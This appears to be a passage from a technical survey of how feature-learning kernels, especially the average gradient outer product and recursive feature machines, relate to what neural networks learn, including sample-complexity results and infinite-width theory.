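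The simplest label-dependent kernel is the tangent kernel at the end of training. Geiger and colleagues found that kernel learning with it gives essentially the same test error as the network. Paccolat and colleagues found the same when they fitted the kernel on new samples, with the kernel slightly ahead at the largest sample size. They also found that the kernel's leading eigenvectors carried almost no information about the label before training but most of that information afterward. Computing this kernel requires training the network first, and using new samples for the kernel fit doubles the number of labels needed.

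Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, dispense with the network. Their tool is the average gradient outer product, the d × d matrix

M = (1/n) Σ_j ∇f(x_j) ∇f(x_j)ᵀ,

where f is any fitted predictor. For a single-index target g(u·x), every gradient points along u, so M is a multiple of uuᵀ. Their algorithm, the recursive feature machine, starts with an ordinary kernel that measures distances equally in all directions. It fits the labels, computes M from the fitted predictor, uses M to redefine distances between inputs, and fits again. Directions in which the prediction changes quickly count for more in the next round. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) notes that the square root of M is the usual choice for the update.

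Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that neural networks do the same thing, with WᵀW becoming proportional to M, where W is a layer's weight matrix. In networks trained on four face-image tasks, the correlation between the two matrices in the first layer ranged from 0.97 to 0.998. Across 121 tabular datasets, the median was above 0.85. They proved the relation only for special cases, such as training one layer at a time from zero. In 2022, the recursive feature machine had the best results on two tabular benchmarks that together cover more than 150 datasets.

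The method amplifies whatever the current predictor already relies on, which is not always the right feature. A network trained to detect lipstick in photographs relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing the lips in all test images with one person's lips lowered its accuracy by about 4 points, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27 points.

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, prove how many samples the first round needs. They fit a fixed kernel to n = d^(p+δ) samples, with δ between 0 and 1, so the fit captures only the part of the target up to degree p. If that part varies along every hidden direction, the leading eigenvectors of M recover those directions, even though the predictions are still poor.

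The kernel needs about d³ samples to predict the target z + H₃(z) well, where z = u·x. For d = 1,000, that is a billion. With p = 1 and δ = 1/2, about 32,000 samples are enough to find u, because the linear part of the fit points along u. The learner can then project the data onto u and fit a one-dimensional curve. For H₃(z) alone, p is 3 and the theorem's sample count is no lower than the kernel's, but gradient descent on reused data finds u with order d samples.

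The theorem assumes inputs of ±1, a polynomial target and hidden directions spread over many coordinates. It covers only the first round, and Zhu and colleagues rely on experiments for later ones. In those experiments, the recursive feature machine found the directions well before its error became small. Some gap to neural networks remains, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified version to narrow it on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

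Theories of infinitely wide networks also use both kinds of kernel. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that in the standard infinite-width limit of a Bayesian network, the average prediction is that of kernel ridge regression with a kernel that depends only on the architecture and the prior over weights, so no feature learning takes place. Feature learning does occur when n grows in proportion to the width, and *Lecture notes* (2026) describes it as an adaptation of the kernel to the inputs and labels together. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites results in which a few numbers are enough to describe the adapted kernel.

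For gradient descent in the mean-field scaling, *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) expresses the final predictor using kernels that compare the hidden activations for two inputs at two training times. As the width grows, these kernels stop depending on the random starting weights. They still depend on the labels, so calculating them requires solving the equations for the whole training run.
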